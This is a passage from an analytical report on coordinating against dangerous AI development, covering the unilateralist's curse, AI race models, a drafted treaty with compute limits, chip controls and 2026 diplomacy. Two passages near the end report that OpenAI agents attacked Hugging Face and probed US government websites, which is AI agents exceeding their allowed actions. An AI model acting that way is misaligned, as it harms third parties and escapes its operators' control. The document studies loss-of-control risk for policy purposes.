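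In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. When the action is harmful (V = −1), a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four agents acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. When the action is good (V = 1), it also reduces the chance that someone acts, from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent. A majority vote among five agents does better in both cases, with about a 3 per cent chance of approving the harmful action and a 97 per cent chance of approving the good one.

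Rival states would find these remedies hard to use. Evidence about a foreign AI project usually comes from spies, whom a government won't expose to persuade others. A vote takes time, and the state that owns the project might demand to take part. Raising the threshold is the most practical remedy because a state can do it without consulting others.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that people acting against the majority have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did by leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Critics have built on this concession, for instance in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, but they accept that further deference could do harm where something else already discourages people from acting alone. Fear of nuclear war already discourages states from launching missile strikes. It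 discourages covert sabotage much less, so the curse probably applies more strongly to sabotage. The model also assumes that everybody wants the common good, whereas a state might attack a safe project just to slow a competitor.

### More rescuers, more mistakes

Suppose that each capable state has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous project, as before, and a 2 per cent chance of attacking a harmless one by mistake. If the states act independently, the chances grow like this:

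| Capable states | Dangerous project stopped | Harmless project attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |

As the number of states grows, the chance of rescue levels off, as in the first section, but the chance of a mistake keeps rising almost in proportion to the number of states. Going from ten states to twenty raises the chance of rescue by 10 percentage points and the chance of a mistake by 15.

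Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how many alarming projects are really dangerous and on what each kind of error costs. Let π be the share that are dangerous, D the harm that a dangerous project does if nobody stops it, and W the harm of a mistaken attack. The expected benefit of having n capable states is

πD(1 − 0.8^n) − (1 − π)W(1 − 0.98^n)

If one alarming project in ten is dangerous and a mistaken attack does as much harm as a dangerous project, the best number of states capable of sabotage is one, and having three is worse than having none. The best number rises to six if a mistaken attack does a third as much harm, and to twelve if it does a tenth as much. If the harms are equal but better judgement cuts each state's chance of a mistake from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the best number rises from one to seven.

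Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a developer has less reason to be careful if rivals might attack its project anyway. In the table, staying harmless lowers the chance of an attack by 18 percentage points with one state and by 71 with ten, but by only 66 with twenty.

The states' judgements would not be fully independent. Allies that rely on the same satellite pictures or the same informer would tend to be wrong together, so an extra ally would add less risk and less protection than the table implies. The figures also cover only a single project. One state that faces ten false alarms has the same 18 per cent chance of a mistaken attack as ten states that face one false alarm.

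The harm from a mistaken attack depends above all on the method. Spoiling a harmless training run sets its owner back some months and a lot of money, and the owner may never find out. A missile strike kills people and may start a war between nuclear powers, in which case W could be as large as D. On these assumptions, having several states able to disrupt a project quietly is better than having one, as long as their attacks stay quiet. With missiles, each additional state adds more danger than protection unless false alarms are rare.

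## Agreements to slow or halt dangerous AI development

States could agree in advance that nobody will build an AI likely to escape control, rather than sabotage developers who try. This kind of prevention is the clearest candidate for the weakest-link rule, because the least restrained developer determines the risk for everyone. That classification is an inference, since research on AI races describes the problem in other terms.

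The weakest-link rule needs two qualifications. It applies only to developers with enough computing power to build a dangerous AI, because a careless developer without it endangers nobody. And a careful developer that finished first might be able to stop everybody else, in which case prevention would follow the best-shot rule.

### Why a race rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

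A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

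s = μ/(en)

(or 1, if that formula gives more than 1). A team with many rivals would rarely win anyway, so it loses little by taking extra risk, and its safety falls as n rises.

In the second version, each team knows its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team wins, and its safety is s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second strongest. The table shows the probability of disaster at maximum enmity, e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

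| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams never reduce the danger, and can increase it, when teams know either no one's capability, including their own, or everyone's. With μ = 10 and no information, the danger stays at zero up to ten teams, and an eleventh raises it to 9 per cent. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger if μ is low and reduce it if μ is high. In the table's example, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 7.3. Extra teams can reduce the danger because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

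This exception gives little support for having many developers. It applies only if skill matters far more than caution and teams stay unaware of each other's progress, which public rankings of AI models make difficult. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, which lowers e.

If all the teams were equally capable, the team with the lowest s would win, and the weakest-link rule would hold exactly. Differences in capability weaken the rule, because a strong team can win despite being careful. The model also assumes that the race ends with the first AI. If later developers could still cause a disaster, each would be another potential weakest link.

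A developer that wants to be careful can still be the weak link. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Suppose a project is dangerous and each capable developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to building an AI as well as to attacking one.

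### When two firms can slow down together

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Once one does, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger may grow as the gap between capability and safety widens.

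Only the more advanced firm's position matters, so the slower firm's restraint gives no protection. Taking the higher of the two firms' capability levels is the same as taking the lower of their levels of restraint, which is the weakest-link rule.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. To see when the firms would keep to the safety level, suppose that the danger above it is a constant rate, λ. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows down while its rival races, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it no longer gains from the rival's restraint. Comparing λ with these two amounts gives three cases:

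- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race.
- If λ lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing can each last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but racing by both cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle case, the firms face the same trust problem as players in the weakest-link laboratory games. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a danger equivalent to λ = 0.9 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3. A leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Two firms that started level with the safety research and both kept pace with it would earn 0.40 each. Both firms prefer both keeping pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

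Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms hold back. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even safety research almost as fast as racing doesn't remove the racing equilibrium when the danger grows steadily with the gap. Starting late also makes cooperation harder. If capability is already far above the safety level, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth and still being exposed to the danger for a long time.

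Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new models become visible only after a lag, L. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race unnoticed during the lag and build a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps permanently even after its rival responds. Pacing fails at any lag in the lowest-danger case and holds at any lag in the highest-danger case. Between these cases, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. With the figures above and a constant danger, that maximum is about 0.2 time units if λ = 0.7 and 0.6 if λ = 0.9.

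Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator stationed inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information usually increases the danger, but in their model teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. When firms interact over a long period, seeing that a rival has not sped up gives a firm a reason to stay slow.

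The model has only two firms, although its designers think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A third firm that always raced would eventually set the frontier by itself, and the other two would then lose profits by pacing without making anyone safer. Retaliation would also be less targeted in a larger group. In one version of the model, pacing lasts because if either firm stops, the other races forever. In a group of ten, a firm that responded this way would punish eight firms that had kept pacing as well as the one that broke the agreement.

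*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers three companies. In a scenario taken largely from the AI Futures Project, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Removing the competition between the companies, before any other change, closes most of the gap between racing and coordination in every case the paper reports. These numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates, so they mainly show that a cap on risk can leave much of it in place.

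### A treaty to halt the race

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. They argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

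The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, but only a few to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where that fails.

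The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous AI.

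To check compliance, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly its rated speed, 16 of them would pass the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Governments would look for unreported chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, informers and their own intelligence agencies. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips, but tamper-resistant controls on the chips could later replace some visits.

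Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding chips. They also think tracking new chips isn't enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

Scher and colleagues' most controversial proposal is to restrict research. Better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and could escape monitoring. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work might be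 enough to police a ban. But a ban on research is a weakest-link task, because if one laboratory in one country publishes a better method, developers everywhere can use it.

The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to a state that stayed out. If that failed, it would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and finally to disrupting the state's AI projects, which would bring back the dangers of sabotage.

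Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. It would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. The halt might last decades. Because the chips would still exist, a state that broke the agreement could restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay a restart by a decade or more.

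The plan also depends on timing, because it restricts training but not existing models. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained an AI able to cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its everyday use, which is much more intrusive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so a limit on new training would not have stopped them. Those agents were far from catastrophic, but the case shows that a limit is less effective the later it starts.

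The plan's designers concede that there is no political will for it yet, and they propose introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest a first goal that might attract more support. They call it an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous AI work, built before anyone decides to use it. A government that doubts the danger could still agree to build one as a precaution.

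### How chip controls reduce the number of consents needed

Chip controls make most states unable to build a dangerous AI whether they consent or not. Take again twenty states that each have a 5 per cent chance of a lapse, which leaves a 0.36 chance that none of them lets a dangerous project go ahead. Now suppose that five of the states control the supply of chips and hold to the agreement with the same 0.95 chance each, and that withholding chips stops nine out of ten projects in the other fifteen. The chance that no dangerous project goes ahead is

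0.95⁵ × 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 0.72

Adding a state with plenty of chips lowers this by about 0.036, and adding a state without them lowers it by about 0.004. The agreement still follows the weakest-link rule, but with far fewer links that matter. (The figures are illustrative.)

Better algorithms would undo this gain. If the number of chips needed kept falling by a factor of three a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years. Many more states and companies could then afford it, and the consent of each would matter. This is the strongest argument for restricting research as well as chips, since otherwise the coalition would have to admit or suppress newcomers every year.

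One state could also attempt a best-shot defence by winning the race to advanced AI, so that it doesn't need other states' consent. Barnett and Scher call the American version a "US National Project", in which Washington races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. They rate its risks of loss of control, war and harmful long-term lock-in as high, while they rate a halt as low risk for loss of control and war and moderate risk for lock-in. These ratings come from MIRI, which favours a halt, so they are not neutral, but the reasoning about loss of control seems right. Racing leaves only one link but makes that link weaker. A single project with a 0.7 chance of staying under control is less safe than five projects with a 0.95 chance each, which have a 0.77 chance of all staying under control.

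### The case for small groups

A worldwide treaty may be the wrong place to start. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni 2021) models a population of 100 people who divide into groups of up to 20. Each person either gives something up to follow a norm for responsible AI research or ignores the norm. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group may lose part of what they own. People then tend to copy those who did better.

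Cooperation spreads more easily when it costs little, when people expect to lose a lot if the group fails, and when groups are small. In a small group, one person's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose a group succeeds if at least half its members cooperate, each of the other members cooperates with probability one half, and failure costs everyone an expected half of what they own. In a group of four, one person's cooperation decides the outcome 38 per cent of the time, so cooperating is worthwhile if it costs less than 19 per cent of what that person owns. In a group of twenty, it decides the outcome 18 per cent of the time, and the limit is 9 per cent.

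LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that separate agreements among laboratories or professional bodies may do more good than a single global set of principles, because successful groups set an example and people who can choose their partners tend to join other cooperators. They also advise against putting many demands in one proposal. For UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which aimed at 193 member states, this means starting with a few commitments that are easy to meet and leaving governments to fill in the details.

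The experiments on group size described earlier, in which pairs cooperated but cooperation broke down in large groups, support the same conclusion. But in the model of LaCroix and Mohseni, a failed group harms only itself. A rogue AI built by a member of one group could harm all the others, so five failures among a hundred groups, which would be a good result in the model, might be a disaster in reality. Cooperation in the model also becomes harder as the required share of cooperators rises, and the weakest-link rule requires everyone to cooperate.

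Small groups could still help with the parts of the problem that don't need everyone. If chip controls work, an agreement between the United States, China and a handful of suppliers might cover most of the danger. MIRI's plan, with its small council and gradual growth, already resembles this. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the danger may be less harmful than understating it, but overstating it is riskier between states, where fear can also prompt an attack.

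### What companies and governments did in 2026

The idea of slowing AI development moved from research papers into politics during 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The statement does not bind any company, since employees cannot commit their employers. Its request is still sensible, because an agreement to slow down will not hold if nobody can check compliance.

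In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. They have a point, because rules that keep newcomers out reduce the number of potential weak links but also protect the incumbents' profits.

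OpenAI slowed down after its agents misbehaved. Axios reported in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. These pauses were worth more than a promise because they limited a company that had shown it could be the weakest link. But OpenAI could start and end them on its own, and they did not limit any other developer.

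On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so any signatory can ignore it. It could make a careless signatory somewhat more careful, since an auditor may notice what managers overlook, but it does not cover developers in China or smaller ones elsewhere. It also sets no common limit on the speed of development, which the race models suggest rivals need.

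The United States and China began to talk in the same month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two presidents also agreed on a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

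When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent added that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This restricts how armies use AI but not how developers build it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

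The channel is the most useful result so far for defence against a rogue AI, because it would make a victim's warning more likely to reach the right country, though that country would not have to act on it. The dialogue does not limit AI development in either country, so it does not restrain the less careful of the two, and it leaves out every other state.

A binding agreement looked distant at the end of 2026. At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi spoke in favour of keeping AI under human control, but he has also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own AI abilities. That may well be fair to those countries, but it would also increase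 the number of states able to train advanced models, and so the number that would have to agree to a halt.

Chips are the hardest issue between the United States and China. MIRI's plan would use chip controls against states outside the coalition, with China as a founding member. Washington already uses them against China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists them among the disputes that the November meeting left unresolved. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they wanted a treaty like MIRI's, they would first have to agree to manage chip controls together.
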